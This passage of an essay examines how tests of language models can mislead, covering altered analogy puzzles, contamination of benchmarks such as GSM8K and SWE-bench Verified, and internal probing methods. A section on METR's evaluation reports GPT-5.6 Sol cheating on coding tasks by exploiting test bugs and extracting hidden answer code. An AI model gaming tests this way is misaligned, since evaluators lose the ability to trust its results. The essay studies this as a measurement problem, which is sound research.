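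Changing the order of the answers gave a clearer result. GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the correct answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. Swapping two answers requires no extra reasoning, so the five extra errors are hard to excuse. They also cast doubt on GPT-4's correct answers to the same five stories in the other order, which it may have chosen partly because they came first.

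### The letter-string dispute

The most disputed problems were letter-string puzzles, which Douglas Hofstadter devised as a small, simple domain for studying how people make analogies. The solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another string in the same way. Here is one puzzle in the usual alphabet and one in a shuffled alphabet:

- **Usual alphabet.** If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to? The last letter moves on by one place, so most people answer *i j k m*.
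- **Shuffled alphabet** (it begins *x y l k w b f z t n* and ends *p d i c s e*). If *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*, what does *p d i c* change to? In this alphabet *n* comes after *t* and *s* comes after *c*, so the answer is *p d i s*. A solver who slipped back into the usual alphabet would say *p d i d*.

In the original study, GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of puzzle in the usual alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, then tested GPT-3 with the shuffled alphabet and changed some puzzles so that letters moved by two places instead of one. It did much worse than people on all but one type.

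Lewis and Mitchell tested this more systematically. They made 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved, and others that used symbols instead of letters. They gave puzzles to 263 people and three GPT models. The prompt included the alphabet even when it was in the usual order, so the extra text could not explain a difference between the versions. They tried three prompts and used the one with which the models scored best.

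People got 75% of the simplest puzzles right, averaged over all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about as well with altered alphabets as with the usual one, but the models did worse when the alphabet was altered, especially with symbols.

The harder puzzles are less informative. Some combined three complications, such as reversing the order of the letters and inserting distracting ones. People got 26% of these right and GPT-4 got 20%, and neither did much worse when the alphabet changed. But scores this low have little room to fall, so this isn't evidence of a robust ability. With one complication, people and GPT-3 look almost equal, at 36% and 33%. But GPT-3's average leaves out the symbol versions, on which people did much worse, because the model was no longer available to test.

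### Did the altered alphabet require counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet adds a demand unrelated to analogy. They argued that a solver has to count to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting.

To test this, they gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being told to, it usually wrote a program to look up the letters' positions. It did about as well as people and much better than GPT-4 without programs. Judging from the list of its errors, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles in which letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved by two.

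Some of GPT-4's errors were also sensible. In the shuffled alphabet, for instance, *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters explains the change equally well. Applying that swap to another string gives an answer that counts as wrong. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, errors of this kind made up 46% of GPT-4's mistakes and 39% of people's.

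Webb and colleagues had named a specific obstacle and tried to remove it, as a good excuse requires. But they also changed several other things. They told GPT-4 without programs to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with programs could reason at length first. When GPT-4 with programs declined to answer, they reran it until it did. They did not test GPT-4 with room to reason but no programs, so the improvement might have come from the reasoning rather than the help with counting.

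One detail supports their explanation. Ten of the puzzles required GPT-4 to extend a sequence by a step of two, and it solved only the one in which it used a program to measure the step. It had room to reason in all ten, so that alone was not always enough. But this is a small group of puzzles, which Webb and colleagues singled out after seeing the results.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that the simple puzzles need no counting, because the solver only has to know which letter comes next. They had checked whether the models could work this out by asking for the next letter in an altered alphabet. GPT-4 was right every time, even for letters that had moved, and it was right 97% of the time when asked for the previous letter. This test is independent evidence against the excuse where letters move by one place.

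The check isn't conclusive, because naming one neighbouring letter on request is easier than solving a puzzle. To solve one, the model has to realise that it needs the new order, compare several letters and apply the rule, all before it writes its first word. A model might be able to do each step but not all of them at once. The counting excuse is therefore weak for Lewis and Mitchell's simple puzzles and more plausible for Hodel and West's, in which some letters moved by two places. The broader excuse, that the models had too little room to work, could still be right.

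Puzzles that need no counting would help test whether counting is the only obstacle. If *a b b c d* changes to *a b c d*, for example, the solver only has to remove the repeated letter, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet. If counting is the only obstacle, a model should solve such puzzles equally well in the usual alphabet and a shuffled one.

Children can cope with unfamiliar alphabets too. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson et al., 2024) compared children, adults and models on short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an alphabet of symbols. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), children and adults transferred the rules easily to the unfamiliar alphabets, and children scored 67% compared with 34% for the models. So the altered puzzles were not very hard, but they could still have been unfair to a model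 that had to answer at once, since a child can look back and forth along a list before answering.

These results all concern older models. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left reasoning models for later work. Those models would be a good test of the excuse, because they can go through an alphabet step by step without running a program. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models scored between 83% and 91% on a benchmark's analogy questions. But the sceptics expect high scores on a standard benchmark, and those scores do not show how the models would handle a shuffled alphabet.

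Small models can have trouble even with the usual alphabet. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small models that had seen two examples mostly solved puzzles that required the next letter. Puzzles that required the previous letter were harder. On these, one model, Gemma, chose the right replacement letter only 24% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. The previous-letter puzzles may be harder because people rarely write the alphabet backwards.

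### When an altered problem is unfair

An alteration is unfair if it adds a demand that is not part of the competence being tested. One way to check is to give the altered version to people. If they also do worse, at least part of the model's drop in performance may come from the added difficulty. The table shows the results of four of Lewis and Mitchell's comparisons. The digit puzzles are grids of numbers with one number missing, which the solver has to infer from the pattern.

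| Alteration | People, before and after | GPT-4, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct story comes second instead of first | 78% → 78% | 100% → 72% |
| Correct story loses its sentence-by-sentence resemblance | 78% → 70% | 86% → 72% |
| Gap in the digit grid moves from the last position to a random one | 72% → 77% | 81% → 48% |
| Symbols replace the digits | 72% → 70% | 81% → 79% |

A simple measure is the model's drop in score minus people's drop. The difference is only about 5 points for the rewritten stories but 39 for the moved gap, where GPT-4's score fell by 33 points and people's rose by nearly 6. The counting excuse does not explain the 39-point difference, since moving the gap requires no extra counting.

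People and GPT-4 both did about as well with symbols as with digits, so GPT-4 was probably not relying on familiar numbers. It seems instead to have relied on the position of the gap. In the usual grid the missing number comes last, so a model can find it by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. When the gap is in the middle, the model has to go back to an earlier place in the grid.

A defender might blame the answer format. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 where the gap was, it was right in all nine cases, so it had not simply overlooked it. But it might still have done better if it could write out the whole grid with the missing number in place. A tester could try that, and if the score recovered, the defender would have a good excuse for the failure.

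A change can leave a problem no harder for people but still require something new of a model, such as identifying the letters in "strawberry". So human scores that stay the same don't prove that the change is fair to the model. Testers need human scores to find out whether the altered problem is harder in general, and a separate check that the model can handle whatever is new.

### Extra details and transparent bags

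Other researchers add a detail to a problem. *Jagged Intelligence* describes GSM-Symbolic, a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant information to a popular benchmark of elementary-school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

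The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. All the models that Apple's researchers tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

A model that answers 185 has probably subtracted the five small kiwis, so the added detail caused the error. That would fit the sceptics' suspicion that the models use every number in the arithmetic, whether or not it is relevant. Any other wrong answer suggests a different problem.

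But the added detail also requires the reader to judge which numbers matter. School problems rarely include useless numbers, so a reader who expects every number to matter might decide that Oliver shouldn't count the small kiwis. Some schoolchildren would probably make this mistake. The failure counts against the model if mathematical reasoning includes ignoring irrelevant facts, but it is only a weak objection to the claim that the model can do the arithmetic. In either case, researchers should test people on the altered problems before concluding that only machines make this error. Newer models also need their own test, because this result is little evidence of how they would perform.

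Tomer Ullman used small changes of this kind to test whether language models understand false beliefs. In a typical story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character who cannot see inside reads the label and believes the bag contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn, so the right answer changes. A model that still answers "chocolate" may have learned how such stories usually end.

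Transparency does add a step, though, because the model has to infer that the character can see through the bag before inferring what the character believes. If the model fails, a tester should ask separately what the character can see. If the model answers that the character sees popcorn but believes the bag contains chocolate, its mistake is about belief. If it answers that the character can't see the popcorn, the mistake may be about transparent bags.

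### Right grid, wrong rule

Testers can also ask how the solver reached an answer. Melanie Mitchell's group did this with ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles that are each about one basic concept, such as inside and outside. People saw coloured grids, but the models usually received rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. When models drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

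Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes one puzzle that nearly everyone saw as being about horizontal and vertical shapes. Claude stated a similar rule. OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. Google's Gemini based its rule on the values of the digits that stood for the colours. The rule fitted the examples, but Gemini's grid was wrong.

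The models' stated rules are fairly good evidence of how they found their answers. Mitchell notes that the rules almost always matched the grids the models drew, even when both were wrong. The evidence is still indirect, because a model might state a rule that has little to do with how it found its answer.

Some of the remaining 30% were rules that fit every example but differed from the one the designer had in mind, so not all of them were lucky guesses. A model that finds such a rule has solved the puzzle as set, but its success is a poor guide to how it would handle other puzzles about the same concept. The digits also gave models a clue that people did not have, and a tester could remove it by changing which digit stands for which colour. A model that relied on the shapes should then do equally well, while one that relied on the values of the digits should do worse.

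Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) conclude that accuracy alone can substantially overestimate models' abstract reasoning on text puzzles and underestimate it on picture puzzles, since a model can misread a picture and still find the rule. A critic who discounts successes on the text version therefore has reason to excuse some failures on the picture version.

### Predicting people without the instructions

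Researchers can also remove information that a model should need. If the model still succeeds, it must have been using something else. Liu and Ding used this method to test Centaur, a model its makers presented as a possible step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It reads a description of an experiment and a record of what one participant has done so far, then predicts the participant's next choice. On many experiments, it predicts people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists built for those experiments.

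Liu and Ding altered Centaur's input in three ways in the four experiments on which it did best. In the first version, they removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened. In the second, they removed everything except the participant's choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

They scored the predictions by the probability *p* that Centaur had given to each choice the participant made. The penalty for each choice is −log *p*, and a lower total is better. With natural logarithms, a correct prediction made with 80% confidence adds 0.22 to the total, and a coin toss between two options adds 0.69.

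Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four experiments when the instructions were missing or misleading. When given only the earlier choices, it beat them in two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

The evidence for this is mixed. Readers can learn a lot about an experiment from its record. In one experiment, the record shows that the participant saw a tree with certain features, pressed J to reject it, and would have gained 50 points by planting it. Most readers could work out the game from a few lines like that. Even a bare list of choices is useful, since someone who has pressed J nine times out of ten will probably press it again. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the task to fall to about chance when information about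 the task was removed, but a sensible person would still do better than chance.

The order to output J is a better test of whether Centaur follows instructions, and Centaur evidently did not follow it. However, Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the participants in the record did not always press J, so ignoring the order was the right way to predict them. The result therefore counts against the claim that Centaur understands instructions, but much less against the claim that it predicts people well. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so the missing material had helped it. Liu and Ding acknowledge this, but suggest that the original text may simply have looked more like its training data.

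To judge how unusual Centaur's behaviour is, researchers need to give people the same task. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) proposes giving people the exact text that Centaur received, with 90% for training and the rest for testing. Researchers could also give people the altered versions. If people who had never seen the instructions also predicted the participants' choices well, Centaur's success without instructions would not indicate a shortcut.

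Other critics compared Centaur with language models that had no special training on one of the experiments. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report that these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur once they had received information about the experiment's structure. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant. This weakens the argument that Centaur's accuracy shows a humanlike mind, because models that nobody proposes as theories of the mind can be about as accurate. But the result comes from only one experiment, and it does not show that Centaur used a shortcut.

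Science (2025) reported that critics had found Centaur could recall too many digits and react at superhuman speed. Centaur is supposed to behave as people do, so exceeding human limits is a failure, though it would be a success for most machines.

### One model, three scores

Sometimes a model finds a way round a test that the designers did not foresee, and they have to decide how to score the result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test consists of more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

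GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
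|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. Scoring alone can make such a difference. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on four. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester drops the attempts with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

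Counting cheating as success is wrong if the aim is to measure programming ability, because finding a hidden answer takes a different skill. Counting it as failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often the model does the work properly. But a failure of this kind is weaker evidence about what the model can do, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

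Dropping the attempts can also be misleading. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, dropping those attempts removes mostly failures, and the remaining score is too high. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. A better test would be to fix the bugs and run the same tasks again. Clearer rules might also help, since METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the model then solved the tasks without cheating, the earlier cheating would have hidden a real ability. If it failed, METR's usual rule of counting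 the cheating attempts as failures would have been correct.

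## Checks for memorised and leaked test questions

A model can also pass a test because its training data contained the questions or answers, or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen unintentionally, because companies collect much of the training data from the public internet, where many benchmarks also appear.

### Recall, near-recall and skill

OpenAI published GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems, in 2021. In one of them, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

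A model could get this problem right by recalling it verbatim, if it had stored the problem with its answer. Or it might have stored a similar problem, in which Maria writes 4-page letters to 3 friends, and reuse the solution with new numbers. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term she takes from Subbarao Kambhampati. The model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data, without the more general ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Finally, the model might have learned the general skill of turning a description into arithmetic from many varied examples.

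A model can solve a word problem by using a general skill, recalling the problem about James's letters, or adapting the one about Maria's. All three depend on training examples, but they predict different results on other problems. Someone with the general skill should cope with most school word problems. A model that recalls James's problem may fail every other problem, and one that adapts Maria's may succeed only on problems very like hers.

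Approximate retrieval is hard to tell from skill because the difference is one of degree. A model that can solve the letter problem with new numbers has learned something general, though narrow. If it can also solve a version about parcels, its method is a little broader. Researchers can only measure how far its success extends to changed versions of the problem.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data, and trained it further on half the questions in a benchmark, or on reworded versions of them. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

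On MuSR, which requires reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves. Verbatim recall cannot explain the improvement on questions Olmo had not seen. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement "shallow". But they concede that a real improvement might not have shown on these puzzles, which were so hard for Olmo that it scored close to chance. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo may have learned how to work through such stories.

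MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, gave a different result. Training on half of the original questions raised accuracy from 46% to 63% on that half but only to 49% on the other, as one would expect from recall. Training on reworded versions raised accuracy to about 54% on both halves and also raised the score on a related programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like skill. Practice on near-copies can therefore produce either a narrow or a broader ability, and one cannot tell which from the benchmark score alone.

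### Searching the training data

The most direct way to look for leaks is to search the training data. Developers typically search it for every run of, say, 13 words or pieces of words that appears in a test question. They then remove the matches, sometimes after a second check. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes a small model, removed an example if it shared such a run with a test question and the two texts were at least 60% alike by a measure of shared word order. This removed 23 examples, but the paper notes that the check does not prove the remaining data is free of leaks.

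Developers can also estimate how much the leaks affect scores by leaving the matched questions out of the test. According to *IronLLM* (2026), this changed most of that model's scores by no more than 2.5 points. The estimate doesn't cover leaks that the search missed.

Such searches miss test questions that appear in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning, using numerical summaries of each text, and used another model to judge the closest matches. They found equivalents of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming-contest benchmark, and of every problem in MBPP. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in a logic benchmark, although Olmo's makers had run their own checks. The makers have since corrected this.

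The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a common programming exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues also counted training examples that posed a more general version of a problem. Any large collection of code will contain such examples, and most human programmers have probably practised on them too.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, because most companies keep it secret. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore point out that it would be unfair to regard Olmo as unusually contaminated just because its makers let others search its data.

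### Asking a model to complete a question

An investigator without access to the training data can give a model the beginning of a test question and check whether it continues word for word. A long, exact continuation of an unusual text is good evidence that the model was trained on it, but a model may predict formulaic text without having been trained on it. Failure to continue the text is weak evidence that it was absent from the training data, since a model may learn from a text that appeared there once and still be unable to reproduce it.

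Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, measured how well a model's continuation of a text shows whether the text was in its training data. They used 11 models with known training data. They gave each model 50 tokens of a text, had it write 50 more, and counted how many matched the original before the first difference. When they compared a collection of texts from the training data with one from outside it, the collection from the training data scored higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

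Their own method reached 95%. It asks the model to predict a word twice, once with similar documents in the prompt and once without. The documents tend to help with new text but often worsen predictions of memorised text. However, the new texts were also more recent than the training data, so part of the difference may reflect their date or subject.

The method largely failed on commercial models. Two Claude models nearly always replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. Two DeepSeek models and Kimi gave similar results for texts from 2026 and for older texts, which they had probably seen. Lau and colleagues accept that a model's answers alone cannot prove that its makers trained it on a particular text.

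### Comparing old and new questions

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. Investigators can compare the model's scores on questions from before and after that date without access to the data. If the model does much better on the older questions, it may have seen them in training, but the newer questions may also be harder.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on two sets of programming problems. It solved 46.8% of the problems in an older benchmark and 17.3% of 110 problems that appeared after the model's release. The two sets come from different benchmarks, so these results don't show how much of the 29.5-point gap is due to leaks.

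The absence of a gap also doesn't show that a test is clean. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that the answer can reach a model even if the question never leaks. For instance, a hospital might keep its test of medical cases private but base the cases on published reports that the model has read. New questions can also follow an old pattern. Or the model may find the answer during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code in METR's evaluation.

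### GSM1k: a new test of the same difficulty

To deal with the problem of unequal difficulty, researchers at Scale AI wrote a new test to match GSM8K, the benchmark that Apple's researchers altered by adding irrelevant details. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI made the test.

Writers looked at three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem with that many steps, without using language models. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then dropped some more so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since large numbers are harder for models, and called the remaining 1,205 problems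 GSM1k. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what share price would give him a $24 profit. The answer is $44.

Two tests with people compared the new problems with the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people each solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. The new test was about as hard as the old one, and perhaps slightly easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a model's lower score on it.

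| Models | Scores on GSM1k compared with GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Phi and Mistral families | Lower for almost every size and version |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families | Lower, but less consistently |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and Mistral Large | Little or no fall, and slightly higher for some Claude models |

The largest drops were about 8 points. With two tests of this size, chance could easily produce a 2-point gap for one model, but not a consistent gap across most of a model family.

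Zhang and colleagues consider two possible reasons why the strongest models' scores fell so little. The models' makers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K. They favour the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of falling, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. If the second explanation is right, the small falls do not show that the strongest models had never seen the test, because a model that can already solve nearly every problem gains little from remembering the answers.

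Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models whose scores fell further assigned higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K, as they would if they had memorised it. The correlation was a modest 0.36, and there were exceptions. The Llemma models, whose training data included a few GSM8K problems, gave the text high probabilities, but their scores hardly fell. Math-Shepherd's score fell a lot, although it gave the text a fairly low probability. It was trained with feedback on each step of a solution, and the researchers suspect that this feedback taught it the reasoning for GSM8K problems without exposing it to the problems.

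A gap between the old and new scores can arise without leaked questions, because a company might train on problems written to resemble the benchmark or release whichever version of its model scores highest on it.

These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them already scored over 95% on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so later models may have been trained on it. More recent audits have focused on programming.

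### SWE-bench Verified: wrong in both directions

Scores on SWE-bench Verified included some credit that models had not earned and left out some that they had. The benchmark contains 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects, including Django, a tool for building websites. A model reads the report and the unrepaired code, then writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies tests that the model cannot see.

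OpenAI published the SWE-bench Verified selection in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each problem, and companies used it to announce their models' progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One reason was that the tests rejected correct fixes. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the report did not mention. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", the name the original programmer had chosen, so a good fix that used another name would fail. In 26, the tests required extra features. For example, one report described a single bug, but the tests also covered two others. The other 7 had various other faults.

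The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests cause failures, so problems with such tests are bound to be common in this group. The audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. The 362 unaudited problems may have faults too, but o3 regularly passed their tests, so those tests are unlikely to reject every reasonable fix.

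If nobody could honestly pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score without cheating or memorisation would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%. It would have been a serious mistake to attribute all their remaining failures to the models' limits.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the report did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this option in about version 4.1 or 4.2.

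OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models for memorised content, questioning them about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the report for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not search the database when the username is missing, and its answer included the real fix's additional check for a missing password.

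GPT-5 knew the fixes and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for this, and people reviewed the strongest examples. There is good evidence that the models remembered some problems, but OpenAI did not say how many each model remembered, so the effect on their scores is unknown. Some of this knowledge is also ordinary expertise, since a person who had worked with Django for years might remember "edit_only" too.

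A good programmer who has never seen the original fix will usually fail a problem with such faulty tests, so failure is weak evidence of incompetence. A model that remembers the fix may pass, so its success may be better evidence of memory than of skill. The 31 nearly impossible problems added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

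Some tests were also too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files changed in the original programmers' fix, so a new fix can break something else unnoticed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong. It also cites an analysis of 251 fixes by an older system on SWE-bench, in which about a third of the issue reports already contained the complete solution. A model can copy a solution from the report without having memorised it, but its success is then only weak evidence that it could have found the fix itself.

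OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Among the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, a review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks and a review by engineers found 249.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. According to the engineers, about 9% of the tasks mainly had tests that were too lenient, which leaves roughly 25% with other faults, such as tests that were too strict or instructions that misled the model. If no model could pass these tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%. Models must therefore have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by having memorised it.

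### Disguising familiar code

Chen and colleagues tried to find out how much familiarity helps on SWE-bench Verified. They kept the bugs the same but reworded the reports, renamed files and functions throughout each project, rearranged the code and rewrote some of it without changing its behaviour. In one example, "QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite".

| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
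| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 problems with the strongest signs of leaks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the reports made little or no difference. The models also needed more steps, mainly to navigate the code. In one Django problem, the number of steps rose from 37 to 217, although the final fix was the same.

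To check whether disguised code is simply harder to understand, Chen and colleagues also disguised the 110 newer problems, which GPT-5.4-mini could hardly have seen. Its score stayed at 17.3%, which supports their view that familiarity explains the fall on the older problems. But the model solved only 19 of the newer problems. If the disguise had reduced its score by the same proportion as on the older ones, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small.

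Familiarity with a project is also different from remembering a particular fix. An experienced Django programmer would work more slowly if someone renamed everything in Django's code. Whether to discount this advantage depends on the claim being made. A company that wants help with Django can count familiarity as useful knowledge, but one that wants help with its own private code should give more weight to the score on the disguised code.

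### What a leak does not show

A model's success on a leaked question is no evidence either way about whether it can do the task. Evidence that the model had seen the test therefore does not show that it cannot do the task, though people sometimes draw that conclusion.

Some models with inflated scores clearly had real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but still solved more than half of the new problems. The four models in the table kept between 75% and 92% of their scores when Chen and colleagues disguised the code. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a debunking of language models.

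A model can fail a question whose answer it has memorised. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes models that had memorised the right fix but put it in the wrong part of the code. This failure counts against them, because finding the fault is part of repairing it.

A leak is still a good reason to withdraw a claim that depended on the affected score. If a company's only evidence that its model can repair software is a contaminated benchmark, the claim has no support until someone tests the model on new problems.

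### Practice papers and stolen papers

Schools make a similar distinction. Teachers encourage students to practise on past exam papers. But an examiner who found that a student had seen this year's paper would cancel the result and perhaps set a new paper, without concluding that the student knew nothing about the subject.

GSM8K has an official set of practice problems, separate from the test. Zhang and colleagues put five of them in the prompt before every question, as is standard. Training a model on the practice problems is therefore like giving a student past papers, and doesn't reveal the test questions as training on the test itself would.

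The comparison with students is weaker for approximate retrieval. Examiners tolerate practice partly because students can work through only a limited number of papers and forget much of what they read. A student who does well on new questions has therefore probably learned a method. A model may have trained on close variants of nearly every question an examiner would think to ask, so a new question in a familiar style is a weaker test for the model than for the student.

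Spiesberger and colleagues consider the reply that this may not matter in practice, because a model trained on all common tasks will be useful for them. This is a fair point about usefulness, since a student who has memorised every type of exam question can also be a good employee if the job contains no other types. But an employer who expects unfamiliar problems needs to include some in the test, whether the applicant is a person or a model.

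## Evidence from inside the model

When researchers cannot tell from new questions whether a model has learned a method or only practised similar questions, they can sometimes learn more by examining the computation that produced the answer, much as a teacher looks at a pupil's working.

### What a score leaves open

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past measurements, while EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula *d* = ½*gt*². On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right. EQUATION gets only 76% because its formula ignores air resistance. But if the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres.

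Anyone who has seen the table can expose LOOK-UP by choosing a time that is missing from it. Testers rarely know what a language model has memorised, so they can't choose a revealing question as easily. Wrong answers are just as ambiguous as right ones. A pupil who writes 36 + 59 = 85 may have forgotten to carry the 1, which is a performance error, or may never have learned to carry.

Some theorists think understanding consists in having the right internal structure, and others think it consists in what a system can do. Chen, Grimm and colleagues do not choose between these views. Defining competence as a capacity to meet a standard of success is closer to the second. On that definition, a model's internal workings matter mainly as evidence of how well it would answer new questions.

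### Finding a component and testing what it does

A network passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and researchers with access to it can record or overwrite any of them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, using a technique called activation patching. They gave a language model the problem "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. They also gave it an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded each component's output. Then they ran the first problem again, replacing one component's output with the one recorded from the second problem.

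If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component helps determine the answer. If neither probability changes, the component probably doesn't matter for this problem, although another component may have compensated. Researchers repeat this for every component and call the set of components that matter a circuit. They can also switch a component off, which they call ablation.

A weaker method is to train a simple program, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's internal numbers. In one of the models, Llama 3 8B, a probe could do this accurately only from about the middle layer on. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. After noticing the head movements that accompanied Clever Hans's answers, Pfungst likewise intervened, altering the movements to see whether the answers changed.

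### A network that memorises and calculates

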